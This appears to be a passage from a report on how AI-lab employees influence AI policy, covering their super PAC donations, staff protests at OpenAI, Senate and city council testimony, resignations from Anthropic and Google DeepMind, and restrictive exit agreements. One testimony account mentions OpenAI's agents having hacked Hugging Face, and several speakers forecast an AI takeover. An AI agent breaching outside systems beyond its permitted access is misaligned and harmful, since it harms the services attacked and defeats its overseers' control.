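At Anthropic, the chief executive and the staff gave to the same side. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a super PAC that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards, and five employees gave it another $2,154,900, including $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, according to filings that Transformer compiled. Ziegler gave $790,000 to Dream NYC. He was its only donor at first and had supplied 72 percent of its money by the end of March 2026, according to figures in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

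A few rich donors therefore also gave most of the super PAC money at Anthropic. But 45 people at Anthropic donated to Bores, about 0.8 percent of its LinkedIn headcount and roughly five times OpenAI's rate.

Some of this agreement comes from people choosing where to work. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was becoming reckless. Jan Leike, who gave Public First $400,000, moved to Anthropic from OpenAI after criticizing OpenAI's priorities. When dissenters leave for a company they agree with, the staff at both companies look more aligned with their employers, even if nobody has changed their mind.

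Anthropic also spends money on politics as a company. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that it had doubled its support for Public First Action to $40 million, and said the nonprofit could not use the money to influence elections. Yet Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to a super PAC that spent heavily for Bores, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. That money may have come from other donors, but outsiders cannot check because the nonprofit can keep its donors' names private.

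The pattern in donations from Google DeepMind staff comes almost entirely from two people. Mission Local found at least $320,000 in DeepMind donations, of which one engineer, Kate Woolverton, gave $250,000. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned in July, gave at least half of the DeepMind money for Wiener.

### Do employees usually give as their employers do?

In most large companies, employees' donations tend to follow the company's. In *How the Workplace Affects Employee Political Contributions*, Jan Stuckatz (2022) compared donations by employees of more than 12,000 US companies with donations by those companies' political action committees (PACs). Employees gave a substantial part of their money to candidates their employer's PAC also supported, and Stuckatz concluded that the workplace influences where people give.

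This design covers enough companies to reveal an average tendency that a study of three AI labs could not, but the tendency is hard to explain. A defense contractor's staff may support a pro-military senator because managers encouraged them, because they and the company depend on the same contracts, or because people who like the military take jobs there. Comparing the same person's donations before and after a change of employer helps, though political views may also influence which job a person takes next.

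Companies cannot use their own money for their PACs' donations to federal candidates, so the PACs rely on voluntary contributions, mainly from managers and other employees. In *How Internal Constraints Shape Interest Group Activities* (2018), Zhao Li of New York University found that donors gave less to these PACs after the PACs supported politicians from the party the donors opposed. Because Li followed donors over time, the study can show people reacting to something their PAC did. But it covers only people who had chosen to fund a PAC, and they disagreed over party rather than a specific regulation.

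OpenAI has no PAC, so its employees had no official list of candidates to follow or reject. Anthropic has a PAC called AnthroPAC. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported in April that employees would fund it with up to $5,000 each a year and that it would give to both parties. It had raised $403,937 by mid-October, according to Transformer. If Li's finding applies at Anthropic, some donors will probably give less after AnthroPAC supports candidates from the party they dislike. A drop in their donations would be better evidence of disagreement inside Anthropic than the large gifts to Public First, which came from people who already agreed with their chief executive.

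Li told Mission Local that the AI donors are "a subset of workers that have strong political opinions", along with money and presumably secure jobs. That description fits Cerón Uribe and Ziegler well, which is a good reason not to treat them as typical of their colleagues.

### The protest of May and June 2026

OpenAI staff objected to Leading the Future through donations and in other ways. In February, after Anthropic's first $20 million gift to Public First Action, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told staff in a memo that OpenAI would not make similar donations. He told CNN that the company wanted to keep control of its political spending (Gold, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*).

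This did not settle the matter, because Brockman's money still linked the company's name to the group. An employee said in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* that staff raised the issue with Lehane's team and then pressed Lehane about it at a tense meeting in May.

Employees also objected to the company's own lobbying, telling management they were disappointed that OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill to shield AI companies from some liability. OpenAI then dropped its support for the bill and endorsed the stronger one with outside audits. The order of events suggests that staff may have influenced the decision, but Transformer does not report how many complained or what management thought of the complaints, and legislators and safety groups had also been pushing for stronger rules.

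On May 28, Build American AI said it supported the stronger Illinois bill but criticized its audit requirement. According to Gizmodo, Brockman insisted the same day that the money for Leading the Future came from him and his wife, not from OpenAI.

Four days later, on June 1, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a public statement to employees, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor article that draws on internal Slack messages. In the statement, OpenAI wrote in bold, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." The company called the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future personal and said it neither directed the group nor had any view into its operations. It also said that groups campaigning on AI should not disguise paid campaigns as popular movements, a practice known as astroturfing.

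Many of the staff who had complained seem to have liked the statement. Wolfe said he was happy with it and disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, told colleagues or followers that they could now show it to congressional staff. He read the line about astroturfing as criticism of Leading the Future, though OpenAI had not accused the group of anything by name. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors had run fake accounts on X.

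The statement left out Lehane's part in creating the group. OpenAI later confirmed that the founders had consulted him, and said he had no current role. Transformer also published a text message from May in which Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, named OpenAI as one of four funders of his project. Leamer later added that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

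Filings show that Leading the Future's only contributors in 2025 were the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and a company listed as Perplex AI, which gave $100,000. The super PAC's receipts up to June 2026 include less than $1 million from anyone other than the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz, so a large secret gift to it from OpenAI is very unlikely. The filings don't rule out a gift to the nonprofit. But Leamer also said that Leading the Future funded his group, so some of Brockman's money could have reached it indirectly. He may simply have thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's, a connection that staff had wanted the company to deny.

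### Brockman's second $25 million

At the end of September, the New York Times reported that the Brockmans would not pay the second half of their pledge. Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the other $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

Semafor credited employees in its headline. They had been persistent, and Brockman had a practical reason to listen, because researchers with their skills are hard to replace. He also explained himself to staff, which suggests that their opinion mattered to him.

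But Brockman reportedly had his own concerns about the group, and Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, also describes an intense public backlash. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in September it had asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, which made its president's support for Leading the Future harder to explain. Four months passed between the June statement and the news about the pledge, so any of these could have been decisive. Brockman's dated messages from the summer would show whether he had doubts before his employees raised theirs.

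The decision did little to weaken Leading the Future before the November elections. The group had kept the first $25 million and still had $31.5 million in the bank at the end of June. Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that Guardrails Alliance began a campaign in October against candidates from both parties who had AI industry support. Two weeks later, Leading the Future was spending on at least 48 congressional races, according to Rozen (2026) in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*.

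## Testimony, resignations and public dissent

Political donations show which candidates an employee supports, but not what the employee has seen at work. People who testify or resign publicly usually explain their reasons, and some describe events that outsiders could not have known about.

A speaker may offer a fact that only an insider knows, a forecast or a policy preference. An engineer who says that colleagues could have stolen a model is reporting a fact that an investigator could check against the company's security records. A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction at 10 percent is making a forecast, which nobody can check yet. Someone who wants Congress to require audits is expressing a preference, which depends partly on values and on how well government agencies work. AI researchers have no special knowledge of either.

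An employee directly contradicts a company's position on a law only by stating a different preference about that law. An employee who reveals a security flaw or predicts a disaster may want the same legislation as the employer.

### The Senate hearing of September 17, 2024

While Governor Newsom was considering SB 1047, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing called *Oversight of AI* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). Its four witnesses had all left the companies they discussed. Helen Toner had served on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until the attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. William Saunders had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff. Margaret Mitchell had been a research scientist at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked at Meta.

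The two witnesses from OpenAI gave the senators different things, as Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, and Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, show:

| | Toner | Saunders |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Scientists at the leading companies seriously intend to build human-level AI | Security flaws at OpenAI would have let hundreds of engineers steal its best models |
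| Forecast | Human-level AI is a real possibility within 10 or 20 years | It is plausible in as little as three years |
| Preference | Transparency rules, licensed auditors, whistleblower protection and clearer liability | Third-party testing, an independent oversight body and whistleblower protection |

Saunders's account of security was the most valuable disclosure. He said that flaws had left GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, exposed to theft for long periods. This claim could be checked against OpenAI's access logs, and it was directly relevant to bills such as SB 1047 that would have required developers to protect their models from theft. He also said that the leaders of the team responsible for controlling future AI systems had resigned after struggling to get resources. That claim is harder to assess because most research teams want more resources than they get.

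Toner disclosed less about OpenAI, although she had taken part in its biggest crisis. She wrote that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line", but gave no example. She mainly argued that Washington treated human-level AI as science fiction or marketing, while some of the people building it expected it within one to three years. Her claim about what they expected can be true even if their forecasts are wrong.

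Saunders's forecast runs until September 2027. It looks less far-fetched than it did in 2024, since by September 2026 OpenAI's leaders were openly referring to the arrival of human-level AI, according to Axios. But even if the forecast proves right, Saunders could be wrong about whether third-party testing would work.

Companies often argued that the science of AI safety was too immature for regulation. Toner agreed that it was immature, but pointed out that this had not stopped companies from building and selling more powerful systems. She saw independent auditors as a compromise between total secrecy and total transparency, because a company could show them confidential information without publishing it.

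Like Toner and Saunders, OpenAI wanted the federal government to take the lead, so their disagreement in September 2024 was mostly about how much the government should require of companies. Toner and Saunders wanted binding requirements, while the federal testing OpenAI proposed six months later was voluntary.

Harris accused technology companies of calling for regulation while their lobbyists tried to kill or weaken every AI bill. Yet he also said that one national law would spare developers the cost of complying with 50 state laws, according to *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress*. That was close to OpenAI's argument. Harris was an adviser to the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy when he testified, as Hendrix (2024) notes in *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*, so he was a policy advocate as well as a former insider. Mitchell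 had co-led Google's AI ethics team until Google fired her in early 2021, so her experience of the company was more than three years old.

### Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025

Sam Altman had testified before the same subcommittee on May 16, 2023. He asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke the licenses of companies that broke safety standards. He also called for independent audits.

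On May 8, 2025, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing AI would be "disastrous". He also warned that it would be difficult to comply with 50 different sets of state rules. His 2023 proposal for an agency that could grant or refuse licenses would itself have required a form of government approval. It covered only models above a certain level of capability, however, so the two statements don't flatly contradict each other.

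Altman was speaking for OpenAI both times, so Saunders's 2024 request for an independent oversight body was closer to OpenAI's position in 2023 than to its position in 2025. But by September 2026, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory rules that resembled several of Toner's requests, so her 2024 testimony is poor evidence of a disagreement with OpenAI two years later.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

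Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had signed Pacing the Frontier, announced on September 8, 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had worked on training models for three years, mostly at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were trying to win the race because they trusted no one else to win it.

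Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026). It contained few new facts. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that Coxon acknowledged he was not revealing secrets about what AI leaders believed. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

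So he was calling it irresponsible to race to build such systems at all, and he did not report that Anthropic had broken a rule. He had also worked there for only four months, which is not long to learn how a company makes decisions.

Two employees who stayed at Anthropic then supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track to" find one. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* restated this as a stronger claim, that the company was not on a path to a plan.

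Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that concern increased with seniority at AI companies. A company could test this claim with an anonymous staff survey, unlike the extinction forecasts. Both men were speaking personally, and Hubinger also said that current models posed little risk. He was worried about AI systems that would help build ever more capable successors.

Hubinger's post is in one respect better evidence than Coxon's. Someone who quits in protest might exaggerate the danger to justify quitting, but Hubinger approved of his employer's efforts and kept his job. However, he is not typical of AI researchers, because Anthropic has long attracted people who worry about this risk.

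Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the dangers, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It said the world would benefit if companies found a lawful and verifiable way to jointly pace the release of powerful models. It did not say Hubinger's estimate was wrong.

Coxon and Anthropic were fairly close on policy. Forlini complained that Coxon had warned people without telling them what to do about it. Coxon argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems, but Anthropic had since June been calling for a coordinated way to pause. They disagreed about what to do before such a mechanism existed, as Anthropic kept building the systems and Coxon no longer wanted to help.

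Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Coxon's warning may be a reason to consider such a bill, but it can't show that a ban is the right response. Hubinger largely shared Coxon's fears and was still working at Anthropic.

### Alex Turner and Google's Pentagon contract

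Alex Turner, a safety researcher, left Google DeepMind after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified work. He gave far more inside detail than Coxon. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes his attempts to stop the deal, with dates.

In February he organized the private petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. About 250 colleagues signed it within a day or two. Senior managers kept telling him that Google would never accept a contract for "all lawful use", a phrase he thought could cover autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He used vacation days to write 25 pages of alternative contract terms, which would have created a review body that could expose but not block contracts that crossed certain limits.

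On April 1 Turner sent the proposal directly to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to their subordinates and never gave him an assessment. Google signed later that month, and Turner found out through a group chat at 11:45 p.m.

Much of this can be checked, because Google should still have the messages. Turner's claims about the contract itself are less well supported. He calls its ethical limits non-binding and weaker than OpenAI's, but he was not part of the negotiations and first heard of the signing from other people. He also reports, in Google's favor, that the company's ethics review apparently led it to stop bidding for a drone contract.

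Hassabis told staff that Google's AI principles had not changed and that the company needed to work with democratic governments. Turner replied that Hassabis had co-written the February 2025 post announcing new principles, which dropped earlier bans on weapons and surveillance. Turner seems right that the written rules changed. Hassabis may have meant that Google still weighed benefits against harms, but that is a much looser commitment than a ban. This account comes from Turner, and Hassabis might make his own case better.

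Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, also resigned over military contracts, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a BBC report that more staff had left or were preparing to. Dean had left by early August, but no public evidence shows that the contract was the reason.

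These resignations concerned a contract, not a law, but Turner also argued for regulation. He concluded that society cannot rely on principled people inside companies to stand firm, and he told Mission Local that the law should require AI companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the federal government.

### Criticizing an employer without leaving

In October 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode said that OpenAI had subpoenaed his private messages, including those with California legislators. OpenAI had sent subpoenas to several nonprofits in connection with Elon Musk's lawsuit against it. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great" and added that he might be risking his career by saying so. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk's case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics.

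Achiam objected to how OpenAI treated its opponents, but did not say whether he agreed with them about SB 53, the law they had just helped to pass. The remark did not end his career at OpenAI, where he still worked nine months later when he signed Pacing the Frontier, though that might not reassure less senior employees.

In September 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents and called this "the big issue". Confirmation from a serving employee is more useful to a legislator drafting a reporting rule than an outsider's suspicion.

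Two days before Coxon resigned, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved safety well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer. According to Nolan, Pachocki favored both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules on the pace of development. OpenAI's request to Congress three days later included no limit on that pace. Pachocki seems to have wanted somewhat more than his company was asking for, although a chief scientist is not a typical employee.

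Safety researchers disagree about whether they should take public stands like these. In an online debate in the second half of 2025, one researcher repeated that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to control it seemed "really bad". Another opposed a pause but thought it important that employees of OpenAI and other labs feel free to call for one.

Turner argues that if people who have pledged never to support autonomous weapons stay quiet while their company sells AI to a military that wants such weapons, nobody will believe their next pledge. He thinks they should explain why staying is consistent with the pledge, admit that they no longer hold to it, or quit.

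The usual argument for staying is that employees can influence decisions. Turner doubts this because the Google contract contained no binding concession to its internal critics. But his own campaign, which got him a lunch with the chief scientist and an answer from Hassabis, depended on his being an employee. Dean's signature on the court brief supporting Anthropic mattered partly because he still worked at Google, and the involvement of Google staff reportedly made some Pentagon officials more reluctant to rely on the company.

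Staff who publicly oppose regulation that their employer supports are much harder to find. The clearest example is Greg Brockman, who donated to Leading the Future. Among ordinary employees, one OpenAI researcher opposed a pause in the 2025 debate, but he was not contradicting his employer, because OpenAI was not asking for a pause. He called dangerous superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity and would have accepted a ban limited to it. He thought a pause would deprive people of AI's benefits and let unused computing power pile up, so that progress would leap ahead once the pause ended.

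Employees who find their company too friendly to regulation may be more common than they appear. They have little reason to resign in protest, and an engineer who thinks an audit bill is unnecessary would not make much of a news story.

### What leaving does to the evidence

Former employees can speak more freely than current staff, but the number who leave in protest is a poor measure of opinion inside the company.

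Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 100 of whom distrust its safety work, and 5 percent of those critics resign publicly. Legislators hear from five people. They would also hear from five if 500 employees distrusted the work but only 1 percent of them resigned publicly. Legislators therefore can't tell from the number of public resignations whether a tenth of the staff distrusts the lab's safety work or half does.

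Selection bias affects former employees' forecasts and preferences more than their factual claims, because people with the gravest fears and the strongest views about regulation are more likely to leave. If Saunders could have stolen GPT-4, the security flaw was real whatever his reasons for quitting, though those reasons might affect how he describes it.

Insider knowledge also goes out of date. On October 5, 2026, the New York City Council heard from Coxon, Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo criticized OpenAI for taking days to discover that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. That matches press reports, but he had left more than two years before the breach, so on this point he was an informed outsider.

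Coxon, who had left Anthropic a month earlier, told the council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. This claim was more useful than anything in his resignation post, because an auditor could test it by sampling code reviews. News reports gave more attention to his forecast that humanity would probably lose control of AI. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three.

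OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent their own representatives. When Speaker Julie Menin asked them to quantify the worst-case risk, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she did not know and that it did not matter whether the figure was 1, 10 or 20 percent, since all were unacceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Dwyer had a reasonable point, because the council would have learned little from a made-up percentage. She also said that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people could control them. A better follow-up would have been to ask to see OpenAI's case for its newest model.

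### Sworn testimony and the FTC's demands

Everyone who speaks voluntarily chooses what to leave out. A resigning researcher can omit evidence that the company behaved well, and a company can answer a question about a specific failure with a general statement about safety. A subpoena can force witnesses to appear and produce documents, and a witness who knowingly lies under oath commits a crime. An oath does much less to make forecasts reliable, because an honest prediction that turns out to be wrong is not perjury.

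Turner and Kokotajlo testified in New York under subpoena, while Coxon testified voluntarily. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not appear despite a subpoena, and Menin planned to go to court. Some members of Congress also want to compel testimony. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, they ask House Speaker Mike Johnson for hearings at which AI chief executives would answer questions under oath.

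On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that agencies use to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the FTC did not name them.

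The law lets the FTC take such testimony under oath and ask a federal court to enforce its demands. Investigators can compare what executives say with what employees wrote at the time. If a safety team warned against a release, its emails would show who received the warning and what they did about it. Coxon could say only that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but the FTC can question people who were in meetings he never attended.

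But the FTC investigates unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. It has good reason to ask whether a company's safety claims were true, but little reason to ask whether employees wanted Newsom to sign SB 1047. It also generally keeps what it collects in an investigation confidential, so legislators and the public may see little of it unless the agency sues or settles.

Investigators can also have political motives. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the demand for testimony from Anthropic's executives seemed to confirm this. The company had been in open conflict with the Trump administration since February. If the FTC questions Anthropic's executives much more closely than its rivals', the public could learn more about Anthropic's failures simply because investigators looked harder for them.

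## Confidentiality and non-disparagement terms

People who join a frontier AI company normally promise to keep its information confidential, so an employee who volunteers an internal email may be breaking a contract, even though the FTC can demand such emails from the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it.

### What each agreement blocks

A nondisclosure agreement, or NDA, forbids sharing confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticizing a company, even with public information.

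Suppose a researcher thinks her company's published safety report is poor. If she has signed only an NDA, she can write an article saying so, as long as she leaves out what she knows from unpublished tests. If she has also signed a non-disparagement agreement, she can't publish the article, even though every fact in it is public.

Companies can define confidential information very broadly. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders separates trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from everything else a company keeps private. He imagines a company whose staff admit to each other that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. Telling outsiders this would reveal nothing about how the technology works, but an ordinary NDA could still forbid it.

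### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper (2024) reported for Vox on May 17, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, that OpenAI's exit papers barred former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives. The papers also barred them from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who signed therefore couldn't explain their silence, and outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee was silent because they were content or because they had signed.

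OpenAI got people to sign by putting their vested equity at risk, that is, shares or share-like units they had already earned. Vox published key documents on May 22. Under the incorporation papers of the company that held OpenAI's equity, a departing employee who did not sign a "general release" within 60 days would lose all vested units. A release normally means giving up the right to sue over past disputes, but according to *OpenAI Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024), OpenAI's release also included the lifetime ban on criticism and the secrecy clause. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

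OpenAI also pressed people to sign quickly. In two cases Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week, the company emailed back insisting on the original deadline. It warned another, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity". A lawyer who drafts such agreements defended much of OpenAI's conduct to Mowshowitz, but thought seven days was far too short. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI did extend the deadline when people held out.

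One former employee declined to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI instead threatened to exclude him from future tender offers, the organized sales where holders of private shares can sell them for cash. He would keep his units but might have no way to sell them.

Daniel Kokotajlo also refused to sign when he left in April 2024. He said the equity he was giving up made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) values the equity at nearly $2 million. By refusing, he kept the right to criticize OpenAI, but the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he was hired still prevented him from telling everything he knew.

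Sam Altman apologized on May 18, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. But Altman had signed the incorporation papers in April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling staff that they must sign a release to keep their units, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the NDA. Executives sometimes sign documents they haven't read closely, so the signatures don't prove that Altman knew, but Mowshowitz found his claim of ignorance implausible because the clause was so unusual. Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, yet Lightcap had signed exit papers with similar language as late as April 29.

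On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers. In a statement quoted by Quartz, it released former staff from existing non-disparagement promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning the company had also promised not to criticize them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes this as releasing a majority of past employees. Kwon later repeated the pledge, with exceptions, in a letter to five senators, according to NDTV.

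The release had weaknesses. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI's stated intention not to enforce a promise was less secure than a new signed agreement, and that the letter did not mention tender offers. One former employee, quoted in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, received an email that lifted the ban on criticism but left the rest of the agreement in place. The same person had received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable, but even if that was right, few people would risk most of their savings to test it.

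### Other companies

Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms, but it did not threaten anyone's vested equity, according to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder. He wrote in mid-2024 that the company had routinely put these terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. It began removing the terms on June 1, two weeks after Vox's first article. McCandlish said that anyone who had signed was now free to say so, although Anthropic would still honor mutual agreements. He regretted that some earlier agreements had been unclear about this, but some former employees objected that the secrecy clauses had been explicit.

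In March 2025, an arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, to stop promoting a memoir critical of the company because of non-disparagement terms in her 2017 severance agreement. She still testified before a Senate subcommittee the following month. Her case concerned social media and China more than AI safety, but it showed that a large technology company, Meta, would enforce such terms years after an employee had agreed to them.

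The standard exit terms at Google and xAI are much less well known than OpenAI's. Companies have been reluctant to publish even their internal whistleblowing policies. The Information reported that when the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin group, campaigned for them to do so, one unnamed company sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

OpenAI has published its policy on raising concerns, which it expanded in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect people who raise concerns in good faith from retaliation, but the company itself decides whether a firing was retaliation. Also in January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company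 accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denied. It also said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised, but outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

### "A Right to Warn"

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies accountable, but that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies themselves. They made four requests, and Saunders, who signed the letter, later explained what kind of information each would cover:

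| What companies should do | What staff could share | With whom |
|---|---|---|
| Stop banning criticism about risks, and stop using vested equity to punish it | Public facts and personal opinions | Anyone |
| Set up an anonymous reporting process | Confidential information about a risk | The board, regulators and an independent expert body |
| Support open criticism | Confidential information about a risk, except trade secrets and other intellectual property | The public as well |
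| Not retaliate against people who go public after other processes have failed | Any confidential information about the risk, but no more than necessary | The public |

Six of the thirteen signers were anonymous, and four of those six still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The letter is therefore evidence that at least five current employees wanted these protections, but a legislator could have invited only Nanda to testify, because the other four were not named.

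Companies could object that they have good reasons for some of their secrets. A rival could copy a training method, and a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon might help someone build one. The signers accepted part of this objection. Their third request excluded trade secrets, and they agreed that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed.

The fourth request is harder to defend because somebody has to decide when a process has failed. It has clearly failed in Saunders's example of an employee who waits 30 days for a reply, hears nothing and then talks to a reporter. But if the company replies on the 29th day that it has looked into the concern and disagrees, the employee might think the process has failed while the company thinks it has worked. An independent body with access to the evidence could judge this better than either of them,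 which makes the second request the most important of the four.

In *The Open Letter*, Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, was baffled that the signers had written about contracts instead of the dangers of AI. He suggested that they speak out and accept the loss. "They can write books," he wrote. Kokotajlo had risked the loss and still could not share everything he knew. But Hammond had a point, since the signers could have said much more about the dangers using only public information.

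### The complaint to the SEC

On July 1, 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They argued that the company's agreements broke an SEC rule against obstructing whistleblowers. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from their law firm, lists four alleged violations:

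- The ban on criticism made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves secret.
- Employees had to give up the rewards that the SEC pays to successful whistleblowers.

The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing an NDA, fine the company for each improper one, make it tell past and current staff about their rights, and direct it to correct its culture of secrecy.

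In a follow-up on August 1, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, asked Altman whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how many employees had asked permission to talk to federal authorities since 2023, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced (Grassley, 2024). A spokesperson replied that OpenAI had voided non-disparagement terms in May and that its policy protected reports to any government agency, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). The reply did not include either of the numbers Grassley had asked for.

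The SEC would not say whether a complaint existed, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024). No penalty against OpenAI over these agreements had become public by late 2026. In May 2026, the SEC fined the retailer Foot Locker for making departing staff give up whistleblower awards. Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) describes this as the first such case under the commission's current chair, Paul Atkins, so the SEC had not brought one against OpenAI in his first year or so. The SEC may have investigated OpenAI and found too little to act on, or it may never have opened a case.

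OpenAI's changes in May 2024 would not necessarily have protected it from an SEC penalty. In its first case of this kind, in 2015, the SEC penalized the contractor KBR even though KBR had agreed to rewrite its agreements and contact the people who had signed them. But a fine might not have mattered much to OpenAI. Foot Locker paid $148,000 over 148 agreements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). At that rate, even 1,000 agreements would have cost OpenAI $1 million, when investors valued the company at about $80 billion.

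### What the law protects

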